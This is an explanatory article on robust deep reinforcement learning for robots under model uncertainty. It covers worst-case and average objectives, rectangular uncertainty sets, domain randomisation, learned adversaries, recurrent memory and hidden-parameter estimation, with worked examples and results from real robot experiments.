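# Model uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning: randomised environment parameters, learned adversaries and their limits

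## Model uncertainty and the ways to train against it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. It often practises in a simulator, because practice on a physical machine is slow, costly and hard on the hardware. No simulator matches the machine exactly, and engineers call the difference in dynamics the reality gap. *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), describes a significant drop in performance when trained programs move from the simulator to the real system. Even a slight change in mass or friction can determine whether a program succeeds.

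Model uncertainty means not knowing, during training, which dynamics the program will meet at deployment. Two families of methods try to prepare for it. One varies physical parameters of the simulator from run to run, and the other trains a second network to hinder the first. Both are workable substitutes for the older, more exact idea of computing the policy that does best in the worst case.

### A robot on an unknown floor

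Suppose a two-legged robot has to cross a warehouse. Its state is the list of numbers that describes its situation at one moment: joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt of the torso and which foot is on the ground. An action is a set of motor commands. The transition model, written $P$, gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. These probabilities depend on the floor. From the same state, a hard push-off that drives the body forward on rough concrete makes the foot slip backwards on wet tile. Friction is an environment parameter, a number that sets the dynamics, and so are mass, motor strength and the delay between a command and the movement.

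A policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions. One run of the policy in an environment is a rollout. At each step $t$ of the rollout the robot earns a reward $r$, say the distance it has just covered, and the return adds these rewards up:

$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation over all randomness. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later rewards less weight. The return depends on both the policy and the transition model $P$, so the same gait may have a high return under one $P$ and none under another.

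The value function $V(s)$ is a policy's expected return from state $s$ onwards. It is high for a robot upright in mid-stride and low for one that has begun to fall. Most training algorithms estimate it, because an action's value depends largely on the state it leads to.

Distance is rarely all that matters. A robot that lunges across the warehouse may reach the far side quickly and knock over a shelf on the way. A safety cost is a second signal, separate from the reward, that counts unsafe events, for instance every step on which the torso tilts past some limit. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, write the usual task as maximising the return while the expected total cost stays within a budget $B$:

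$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{r}(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c}(\pi,P)\le B$$

Both quantities depend on $P$, so a robot that stays within its budget on concrete may exceed it on tile, even if it still gets across.

### Chance, scarce data and bad sensors

Other troubles look much like model uncertainty from the outside and call for different remedies.

Chance is the most familiar kind of uncertainty. Even on a floor that never changes, a robot's foot sometimes lands on a pebble. The transition model already covers this because it consists of probabilities, and ordinary training teaches the policy to handle such events. The unknown friction is different because nobody has a reliable probability for it, and its value stays the same for the whole crossing. The effects of pebbles tend to even out over a thousand steps, while friction that differs from the model's value pushes every step in the same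 direction. Decision theorists use "uncertainty" for chance with known probabilities and "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown, a convention that *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) follows. Machine-learning papers tend to call chance "aleatoric" uncertainty and lack of knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty.

Estimation error comes from having too little data about the right environment. If engineers infer the transition model from logged steps on the floor where the robot will work, the estimate will be off, but it improves as the log grows. This error was the original concern of Nilim and El Ghaoui in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They drew a statistical confidence region around the estimated probabilities and planned for the worst model inside it. A policy that is optimal for the worst case in such a region earns at least its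 worst-case return with a probability no lower than the chance that the region contains the true model (a textbook exercise in Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). However, collecting more data in the training environment cannot remove the part of model uncertainty that comes from deploying somewhere else, as when the logs come from a dry warehouse and the robot will work in a wet one.

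Observations can also be corrupted. If a faulty sensor reports the torso as upright when it leans by five degrees, the physics has not changed, but the policy acts on a wrong reading. Moos and colleagues put this problem in its own category, alongside changes in the transition model, outside forces on the body, and tampering with the action between the policy and the motors. They add that a distorted observation appears to the policy as a change in dynamics. An unexpected next state looks the same whether the floor slid or the sensor misread, which is one reason research on the two problems overlaps.

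### Three objectives

What should training maximise when the transition model is in doubt? The nominal environment is the single unmodified environment that serves as the reference for training; call its transition model $P_0$. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the return there and hopes for the best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,P_0)$$

Alternatively, the designer can spread training over many environments. Let $\xi$ stand for the environment parameters, let $P_\xi$ be the transition model they produce, and let $\rho$ be a probability distribution over $\xi$ that the designer picks. The average objective is

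$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi,P_\xi)\right]$$

The worst-case objective needs no probabilities, only an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of transition models against which the policy should be robust:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;J(\pi,P)$$

With a safety cost, the worst-case version also tightens the constraint by requiring the cost to stay within $B$ under every model in $\mathcal{U}$. The model that most reduces the reward need not be the one that most raises the cost.

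A small made-up numerical example shows how much the objectives can differ. Policy A takes long, fast strides, policy B is more moderate, and policy C shuffles.

| Policy | Low friction | Nominal friction | High friction | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 90 | 63.3 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 85 | 80 | 68.3 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 62 | 61.3 | 60 |

Policy A scores highest on the nominal objective (100), B on the average (68.3) and C on the worst case (60). Each is the right choice for its objective, and none of them is badly trained.

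Weighting each floor by one third in the averages was a choice. If low friction has probability $w$ and the other two floors share the remainder equally, A has the best average when $w$ is below about 0.24, B has the best from there to about 0.51, and above that the shuffling C wins even on the average. A designer who says "we trained for average performance" has therefore specified very little unless they also state the distribution.

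The worst case is just as sensitive, but to the edges of the set. If we drop the low-friction floor from $\mathcal{U}$, the worst-case scores become 90, 80 and 62, making A the most robust policy. If we add a sheet of ice on which every gait scores 0, all three policies tie at 0 and the objective can't distinguish between them. This sensitivity is behind the standard complaint about worst-case training. Moos and colleagues note that it tends to produce policies with only mediocre performance across the possible environments, and that where the simulator was already close to reality, a policy trained without any robust method does better on the real system.

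### The robust Bellman equation

As it stands, the worst-case objective looks very hard to compute, because each candidate policy has its own worst transition model and finding that model is itself hard. Grand-Clément proves that even checking how badly a fixed policy can do is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof uses a network with a reward at one point, where an opponent picks the transition model so that a walker returns to that point as rarely as possible. If the network contains a tour that visits every other point exactly once before returning, that tour is the opponent's best plan. Deciding whether a network contains such a tour is a classic NP-hard problem.

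A structural assumption called rectangularity makes the problem tractable. It says that the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{U}(s,a)$$

In terms of the imagined opponent, the choice of next-state probabilities at one state and action places no limit on the choice at any other. (A looser version separates the states but lets the actions within one state share their uncertainty.) The worst case then splits into many small local problems, and the optimal value function satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

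$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The ordinary Bellman equation, on which most of reinforcement learning rests, is the robust equation without the minimum. To see the minimum's effect, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a walking robot's next state is worth 50 if it is upright and 0 if it has fallen. A long stride earns a reward of 5 and ends in a fall with a probability between 0.05 and 0.40, depending on the floor. A short stride earns 1 and ends in a fall with a probability between 0.01 and 0.10. With the lowest fall probabilities, the long stride is worth 5 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 50 = 47.75 and the short one 45.55, so the long stride is better. With the highest, they are worth 32 and 41.5. The robust equation uses the highest fall probabilities, so the robot takes the short stride.

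An algorithm can solve the whole problem by starting from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with a discount factor of 0.9, about 44 sweeps reduce it to less than one per cent of its initial value. The same recursion works for the safety cost, with a maximum over $p$ instead of the minimum.

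The uncertainty about the warehouse floor is not rectangular, because one friction value applies to every step the robot takes. Low friction is bad at push-off, where the foot slides, and high friction can be bad a moment later, when the toe catches on the ground. A rectangular set that includes both values lets the adversary switch from low to high friction within a single stride. No real floor does this, so a policy that guards against it gives up return without any benefit.

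An example adapted from Grand-Clément quantifies the loss. A one-step problem starts in either of two states with equal probability, and an unknown $p$ between 0 and 1 governs both. In the first state, the best action gives a reward of 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. In the second, a safe action gives 0, and a gamble gives 1 with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise. A policy that gambles half the time in the second state has an expected return of 1/4 whatever $p$ is, because changing $p$ has equal and opposite effects on its expected reward in the two states. If the opponent can set $p$ separately in each state, these effects no longer cancel, and the best guaranteed return is 0.

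Coupling can also make memory useful. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the decision-maker faces the same choice between two actions every second step. One action always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the decision-maker doesn't know in advance which is which. The best policy without memory picks each action with equal probability every time. A policy with memory does this only once, then uses the outcome to choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each visit to the good state, the return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. If the opponent could swap the two actions at every visit, the first outcome would give no information about the next, and memory would offer no advantage. A robot that shortens its stride after feeling its first step slip is using the same kind of coupling.

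Iyengar had already warned that rectangularity suits only some problems, and suggested using time scales to judge which. In a road network, conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, so an opponent who chooses afresh is a fair model. A data network revisits its nodes so quickly that the delays have hardly changed, and the walking robot is more like this case. Still, changes over time do less damage than one might expect. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that in a long-running discounted problem where the opponent chooses separately for each state and action, the worst case is the same whether the opponent fixes the probabilities once or changes them at every step. The loss comes from ignoring the links between states and between actions, and there is no computationally easy way to restore them. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision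 Processes* (2025) observes that the error-shrinking recursion does not exist for non-rectangular sets. A theorem in Grand-Clément's notes states that the recursion can give the right answer for every possible reward, starting point and discount factor only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set is rectangular across states.

### From exact worst cases to structured approximations

The idea of planning for the worst transition model reached reinforcement learning by two routes, one of them through operations research. Satia and Lave studied Markov decision processes (the states, actions, rewards and transition model described above) with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. About thirty years later, Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, made these problems computationally tractable. Iyengar identified the role of rectangularity, and both works used uncertainty sets that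 are derived from data and keep each local minimisation quick to compute.

The other route came from control engineering. From the 1980s, engineers developed H-infinity control, which designs a controller to be as insensitive as possible to the most harmful disturbance. This can be treated as a game over the quantity $\|z\|^2-\kappa^2\|w\|^2$, where $z$ is the error and $w$ is a disturbance injected by an opponent. The controller tries to make this quantity small and the opponent tries to make it large, with $\kappa$ setting how heavily large disturbances are penalised. Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this game to learning, with one agent that controls and another that disturbs. On a linear pendulum task, their method found the same solution as the analytic theory. On the harder, nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up, the robust controller still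 worked under changes in the pendulum's weight and friction that made a standard one fail. The pendulum has very few state variables, but training a learner against a learned opponent does not depend on the system being small.

The running time of the recursions from operations research depends on the size of the problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui were considering finite sets of states and actions when they wrote that robustness came "at practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar timed robust and ordinary planning on random problems with ten actions per state. With 500 states, the robust recursion took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one. With 2,000 states, it took about 650 seconds against 136. He called these results preliminary and his code unoptimised, so the ratio matters less than the number of states, which reaches $10^{30}$ for a robot with thirty state variables, each divided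 into only ten intervals.

Deep reinforcement learning avoids the table of states by using a neural network to estimate the value function, but this does not help much with computing the minimum. When states are continuous, $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is a set of probability distributions over a continuous space, and the algorithm would have to search it again for every state and action in every batch of training data. The search also relies on the network's value estimates, including those for states that no rollout has reached, where they are least reliable. An ordinary simulator only produces samples from its own transition model, so it cannot directly supply the worst distribution in a set. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that evaluating the robust recursion can be prohibitive in practice even when convergence is assured. In *Robust Adversarial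 Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) likewise attribute the field's shift to approximations to the computation required by the nested maximum and minimum.

Both popular approximations replace the full set with structured uncertainty, a form of variation chosen in advance because a simulator can produce it. Domain randomisation draws parameters such as friction at random for each rollout and usually maximises the average return. The learned adversary is a second policy that is rewarded when the first does badly and can, for example, push the robot during rollouts. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* justifies this approach by arguing that modelling errors and changes in friction or mass can all be treated as extra forces on the system.

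Randomised parameters and learned adversaries differ in how they treat the coupling that complicated the exact theory. A simulator that draws one friction value per rollout keeps it fixed throughout, so the policy trains only on floors that could exist. Sampling needs no recursion over worst cases, so keeping the value fixed adds no difficulty, but the policy is trained for average performance. An adversary that can push in a new direction at every state is closer to the rectangular opponent. It searches for bad cases, including combinations of pushes that no single change of floor would produce.

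Neither method covers changes outside the form its designers chose. For example, a robot trained on every friction from ice to rubber has had no practice walking with a heavy box on one shoulder. Queeney and colleagues' main objection is that when designers do not know what form the disturbances will take, training against one convenient form may guarantee neither performance nor safety.

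## Training across randomised environment parameters

Domain randomisation changes little in the learning algorithm itself. The designer picks the environment parameters $\xi$ to vary and a distribution $\rho$ over their values, usually a separate range for each. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a value of $\xi$ from $\rho$, say a friction coefficient of 0.4, a torso 2 kg heavier than nominal and a motor delay of 20 milliseconds.
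2. Set the simulator to these values, which fixes the transition model $P_\xi$.
3. Run the current policy for one rollout and record the states, actions and rewards.
4. Pool the record with rollouts from many other draws, and adjust the network so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Pooling works because $\rho$ does not depend on the policy. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the gradient (the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the return fastest) passes straight through the average:

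$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi_\theta,P_\xi)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta,P_\xi)\right]$$

A batch of rollouts from random draws therefore estimates the gradient of the average objective, even if each environment contributes only one rollout. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a large version of the cycle, which OpenAI built to train a robot hand. A pool of 384 machines, each with 16 processor cores, ran the policy in simulations with different parameters, and one machine with eight graphics processors computed the updates. Together they produced about two years of simulated experience per hour.

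The expectation in step 4's "better than expected" comes from the value function. The same upright posture is worth less on ice than on rubber, so if the value network's only input is the posture, training will penalise the policy's actions for low returns caused by the floor. The true parameters $\xi$ are available in simulation, and the value network isn't needed at deployment, so designers can give $\xi$ to the value network but not to the policy. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, call this an omniscient critic.

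### Drawing once per rollout or at every step

The usual practice is to draw the physical parameters at the start of a rollout and hold them until it ends. If the simulator drew new ones at every step, the policy would face a single transition model, the average of all of them:

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\right]$$

If friction is redrawn at each stride, the unknown friction becomes ordinary chance. For example, a robot's one-metre strides might lose either nothing or 20 cm to slipping, with equal probability. With a new draw at each stride, 100 strides carry the robot about 90 m, give or take a metre. With one draw for the whole crossing, they carry it either 100 m or 80 m. A policy trained only with a new draw at each stride therefore gets no practice with errors that persist.

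There are also practical reasons to draw parameters once per rollout rather than at every step. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that changing parameters at every step greatly increases the variance of the training data and usually means rebuilding the simulation each time. In their example, the cubes in a stack change size while their positions stay fixed, so neighbouring cubes separate or overlap. Moving the cubes to repair the stack once, at the start, does no harm, but doing so at every step creates motion that no force caused. Muratore and colleagues also concede that drawing per rollout has become standard "without a rigorous theoretical justification".

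Some quantities fluctuate from moment to moment, so designers redraw them during a rollout. In Peng and colleagues' simulator, the time between two actions is 40 milliseconds plus a random extra, drawn afresh at every step. The average extra is also randomised, between 1 and 8 milliseconds, but stays fixed within a rollout. The policy therefore has to cope with delays that vary from step to step and with not knowing how much they vary. A delay can also stay constant for a whole rollout, as in *Ada-BFM* (2026), a system for humanoid robots that draws the lag of its depth camera at each reset.

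The newest systems differ in how often they resample parameters. *GOTT* (2026), which trains robot hands, resamples every physical parameter at each reset. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) assigns each simulated environment its own object mass at startup and never changes it. If enough environments run in parallel, the training data still cover many masses, but longer training adds no new ones.

### What a range table contains

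Papers on robot learning usually list the varied parameters in a table. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion*, trained a robot with wheels on its legs to dodge fast-moving objects, and tested it with thrown boxes, kicks and a poking stick. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) deals with a robot hand that turns and shifts an object in its grasp. Their main entries are:

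| What varies | Wheeled-legged robot (Zhao and colleagues) | Robot hand (*Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*) |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Coefficient from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 2 times nominal |
| Mass | Body: 1 kg lighter to 3 kg heavier; limbs: 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | Object: 10 to 100 g |
| Centre of mass | Shifted by up to 3 cm | Shifted by up to 5 mm per axis |
| Motor response | Stiffness and damping 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | Controller gains 0.5 to 2 times nominal |
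| Delay | None listed | Object's position arrives 0 to 150 ms late |
| Random disturbances | Forces up to 10 N, torques up to 10 N·m | Sudden accelerations, with a probability per step between 1/3,000 and 1/30 |

Stiffness and gain describe how hard a motor pulls when a joint is away from its target angle, so varying them imitates stronger and weaker motors. The hand's delay affects observations rather than physics, but training varies it in the same way. The hand's object mass varies by a factor of ten, whereas the robot's limbs vary by 30 per cent at most, as one would expect when only the robot is known.

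The pushes in the last row differ in kind from the other parameters. Mass and friction describe the body and the floor, while a push intervenes in the middle of a rollout, much as a learned adversary does. But these pushes are chosen at random, without regard to the robot's posture. In *Whole-Body Dexterity*, each push on the object lasts 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, with a random direction and a random strength below a cap. The cap is zero for the first 2,000 training iterations, rises steadily over the next 8,000 and then stays at 20 N, so that the policy can learn the task before the disturbances become severe. Random pushes are easy to generate, but they seldom come at the worst moment. If a shove can topple a walking robot only during a tenth of its stride and only from a quarter of all directions, just one random shove in forty can topple it.

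### Why memory helps

A puck at rest looks the same whatever its mass. If a force of 2 N pushes it for a tenth of a second, then, friction aside, it moves off at 1 m/s if its mass is 200 g and at 0.5 m/s if its mass is 400 g. Anyone who knows both the push and the resulting speed can work out the mass, but neither is enough alone. A memoryless policy, written $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, chooses its action from the current state only, so it must use the same push for light and heavy pucks that look alike. At best, that push works tolerably for both. The policy can still push again if the puck stops short, so the compromise matters less where the task allows second attempts.

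A policy with memory chooses each action from the whole history, $\pi(a_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_t)$. Because the parameters stay fixed during the rollout, it can learn from the first push and then treat a light puck differently from a heavy one. The common design is a recurrent network, often a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which keeps a list of numbers and updates it with every observation. Nobody has to specify that the list should encode mass or friction, because training reinforces whatever contents raise the return, and in a randomised simulator information about the parameters raises it.

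Peng and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with seven joints, which had to push a puck to a random spot on a table. They varied 95 parameters over wide ranges, including the mass of each arm segment (a quarter to four times nominal), the damping of each joint (0.2 to 20 times) and the puck's friction (0.1 to 5). The reward depended only on whether the puck was within 7 cm of its target. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the joints of the real and simulated arms moved visibly differently when following the same commands.

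| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Memoryless, plus the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Ten trials are enough to show that the unrandomised policy fails on the real arm. The advantage of memory there is less certain, since it rests on about 25 successes in 28 trials with memory against 8 in 12 without. When Peng and colleagues retrained the recurrent policy with one source of variation removed, success on the arm fell to 64 per cent without variation in the arm's mass, 48 per cent without variation in friction, 29 per cent with a fixed time between actions and 25 per cent without sensor noise. Varying the timing and adding noise thus mattered more than varying mass or friction.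 They also stuck a packet of crisps under the puck, a change the policy had not met in training, and the recurrent policy still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials.

### OpenAI's robot hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the method to a machine that is much harder to control, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes. They centred their ranges on measured values and made them narrower than Peng and colleagues' ranges, varying masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal and friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times. They also added action delays, slack in the motors, small random forces on the block and brief failures of the tracking system. The simulator remained crude in places. It turned the joints directly, for example, whereas tendons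 move the real fingers.

In simulation, the policy reached the maximum of 50 successes in the median trial. On the real hand the median was 13, and the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. When groups of variations were removed one at a time, the median fell to 8.5 without observation noise, to 2 without the physical variations, and to 2 without the added delays, slack and random forces. A policy trained with no variation had a median of 0. Andrychowicz and colleagues interleaved the trials on the same hand in case its condition changed, so these comparisons are fairly clean.

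The evidence on memory is stronger here than in the puck experiment. Memoryless policies had a median of 3 or 3.5 on the real hand, depending on the value network, against 13 for the recurrent policy. The memoryless policies often got stuck until time ran out. Both kinds learned equally fast and equally well in a simulator without variation, and the memoryless network fell behind only when the environments differed, so it was not too weak for the task. The team also examined the recurrent network's internal numbers after five seconds of handling a simulated block, and could predict from them alone, in 80 per cent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

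Learning to turn the block took about three years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of actual time) without randomisation and about 100 years (50 hours) with it. The resulting robustness was also limited to what the designers had varied. A further-trained policy managed a median of only 5 turns with an eight-sided prism, and attempts with a ball never got beyond a few. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that they had failed to randomise any parameter related to rolling, or that rolling objects are more sensitive to details such as screw holes in the hand. A later OpenAI project widened the randomisation ranges automatically as the policy improved, and applied this method to a Rubik's Cube.

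### Estimating the hidden parameters

Rewards are the only signal that trains a recurrent policy to use its memory. Privileged teacher-student training splits the learning into two stages. First, a teacher policy learns in simulation with the true parameters, or the exact shape of the ground, among its inputs, which is easier because nothing is hidden. Then a student policy, which receives only the data the real robot's sensors will provide, learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from its recent history. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the scheme to work by Lee and colleagues in 2020, in which a four-legged robot crossed varied terrain without training in the real world.

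Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the estimate explicit. A first network compresses the true parameters $\xi$ into a short code $z$, and the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ learns to act with that code as an input. A second network, $\phi$, then learns to recover the code from recent states and actions by minimising the squared error

$$\left\|\phi(s_{t-k},a_{t-k},\ldots,s_t)-z\right\|^2$$

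where $k$ is the number of past steps it receives. On the real robot, $\phi$ replaces the true parameters and adjusts within a fraction of a second. He and Xu place transformers, the networks behind language models, in the same family: in 2024 Radosavovic and colleagues had one control a humanoid outdoors, adapting from its recent history with no change to its weights.

A teacher policy that receives the floor's friction as an input never needs to take a cautious test step, so a student trained to copy it gets no examples of testing. But a recurrent policy trained directly on the return can learn to test the floor when the information is worth the delay.

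Knowing the environment's parameters matters more in some tasks than in others. In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on five simulated tasks. In one, an arm had to put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right, with the mass hidden. Their method, which estimates the hidden parameter from the history and passes it to the policy, scored about 555. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without an estimator, scored about 75. But soft actor-critic did better when the task was to throw a ball of unknown mass at a goal, scoring about 946 against 789 for their method. Estimating the parameter gives the network more to learn, and may not be worthwhile where one motion works for most masses.

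Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, using a real robot arm that pushed a box to a target. For each method, they trained three policies separately and ran each one five times on every combination of three table surfaces and four box fillings. The "context" is a code that a network infers from a set of recent steps. They trained this network in three ways: to output the true parameters, to provide information that helps predict the next state, or to provide information that improves the policy's own objective. The baseline was an ordinary memoryless policy trained with domain randomisation.

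| What the context network learned from | Success, mass and friction vary | Success, centre of mass varies too |
|---|---|---|
| No context (baseline) | 69% | 32% |
| True parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Predicting the next state | 78% | 48% |
| The policy's objective | 78% | 31% |

Predicting the next state was the most dependable method here. The last row combines three policies with very different results, as one failed to learn even in simulation while the best reached 63 per cent. Estimating the true parameters gave almost no improvement, and when the centre of mass varied, its average return was lower than the baseline's. One plausible reason is that different combinations of mass, friction and balance can produce nearly the same motion. A network trained to identify the right combination then has to learn distinctions that do not matter for pushing, and may still get them wrong.

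By contrast, on a simulated pendulum with unknown gravity, length and mass, estimating the true parameters did about as well as the other two methods. Iannotta and colleagues also found that using 30 past steps instead of 10 on this task tended to lower the return slightly. They attribute this to the start of each rollout, when the policy has to act before the estimator has the history it needs.

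### Robots trained this way in 2026

Computing time limits the method less than it did in 2018. *Isaac Gym* (2021), a simulator that runs on graphics processors, reproduced a version of OpenAI's block-turning task in simulation and reached 37 successes in a row in just under six hours, compared with about 17 hours for the original system. He and Xu report that four-legged robots now learn to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Most of the recent results are "zero-shot", meaning that the policy goes from the simulator to the robot with no further training.

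Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, trained a 1.8 m humanoid with varied friction, motor parameters, body mass and centre of mass. A lightened version of the robot ran 100 m on an athletics track in 14 seconds. The policy received its last ten observations, covering a fifth of a second. In simulation, a network that treated them as one flat list reached a maximum of about 6 m/s, while recurrent and attention-based networks followed a command of 6.5 m/s. Besides revealing hidden parameters, the history helps the policy estimate the robot's motion, because each footfall at that speed shakes the sensors so violently that a single reading provides little information about it.

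Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, gave another humanoid a depth camera and trained it in simulation, with 4,096 copies on varied terrain that included gaps up to 80 cm wide and platforms up to 40 cm high. The real robot climbed and descended stairs in all 40 trials, crossed an 80 cm gap in 19 of 20 and mounted a 40 cm platform in all 20. It also crossed a 90 cm gap in 17 of 20 trials and mounted a 45 cm platform in 19 of 20, both slightly beyond the training ranges. In a longer test, it walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a reset or a misstep.

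These are strong results for whole systems, but they do not measure how much randomised dynamics contributed. Huang and colleagues used the same randomisation for all the policies they compared, and Yu and colleagues' ablations concern foot placement, symmetry and style of motion. Other parts of the system seem to matter as well. He and Xu recount that in 2018 Tan and colleagues could not get a four-legged robot's gait to transfer by varying the dynamics alone, and first had to model its motors better.

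### What the average leaves out

The average objective weights each environment by its probability, so policy A, which scored 0 on the low-friction floor in the earlier example, still had the best average when that floor was rare enough.

Harmful environments are often rarer than any single parameter's range suggests, because the harm comes from a combination of values. Suppose low friction, weak motors and a heavy load are dangerous only together, and each means the worst tenth of its range. Independent, uniform draws then produce the combination about once in a thousand rollouts, or about four times in a batch of 4,096 environments. The policy gets little practice in those four, and updates from the other 4,092 can outweigh what it learns there.

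Memory reduces this conflict. If the first few steps reveal the type of floor, the policy can use a fast gait on concrete and a careful one on ice. But rare floors still supply little training data, and the policy must take its first steps before it has any information about the floor. Andrychowicz and colleagues observed that their robot hand sometimes dropped the block soon after a trial began, and suggested that the policy had wrongly estimated some property of its environment.

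A high average return also does not guarantee a good return in the one environment where the robot ends up. If returns lie between 0 and 100 and average 95, as many as one environment in ten could have a return of 50 or less, or one in twenty a return of 0. Nor does training on a disturbance guarantee that the policy survives it. Huang and colleagues gave their simulated runner 50 sudden pushes in each direction, all of the largest size used in training. At 5.5 m/s it recovered from all of them, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56 per cent of the backward pushes and 72 per cent of the sideways ones. They attribute the falls to motors already near their limits. More practice with pushes would not make the motors stronger, and a reward that penalised falls more heavily might well have produced a slower runner.

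Safety costs average out in the same way. Suppose a robot's safety budget allows it to tilt too far on at most ten steps per crossing. If it does so on 5 steps on ordinary floors and on 100 steps on the one floor in twenty that is icy, its average cost is 9.75. The robot therefore meets the budget on average across the training floors, even though it uses ten times the budget on ice.

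## Choosing which parameters to vary and how widely

A policy is trained only in the environments that $\rho$ produces. If training friction runs from 0.3 to 0.8 and the real floor has a coefficient of 0.2, the policy first encounters such a floor at deployment. A wider range would cover that floor, but it can also change which policy training favours. In the earlier example of three gaits, the shuffling policy C had the best average once the slippery floor made up more than about half of training. Repeatedly extending the friction range downwards pushes training towards shuffling, which makes the robot slower on every floor unless memory lets it tell the floors apart.

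Wide ranges also spread training more thinly. If ten parameters vary independently and uniformly, and the designer doubles every range to be safe, only about one rollout in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ falls within all the original ranges. The real loss is smaller than this because practice in similar environments still helps, but it grows with each additional parameter varied.

### A cart-pole experiment at both ends

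Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, ran into both problems on one machine. A motor drives a cart along a short track, and a pendulum hangs from the cart on a hinge. The policy has to swing the pendulum up until a separate controller can balance it. Their first policy, trained without variation, reversed the motor so violently that a plastic wheel broke in less than two seconds. They then smoothed the motor commands with a filter and trained new policies with different parameters varied. In the randomised runs below, the ranges started at zero width and grew over the first 100 or 500 training episodes.

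| Varied in training | Swing-ups in simulation with severe noise | Real cart |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two policies) | 82 and 83 of 100 | Failed |
| All physical parameters, ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters and hinge damping, ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters, ±5% | 100 of 100 | Succeeded |

One policy trained with every parameter varied kept the real pendulum swinging for 200 seconds without getting it upright. The successful policy usually needed 15 to 40 seconds, including the handover to the balancing controller.

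Xu and Tran chose the three motor parameters using a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each parameter affects the motion. They picked parameters with low to moderate influence rather than the most influential ones. Their balancing controller had already transferred from a simulator without variation, so they trusted the model and wanted only enough variation to stop the policy from relying on its exact values. For a robot that will operate on unfamiliar floors, the most influential parameters would be the ones to vary.

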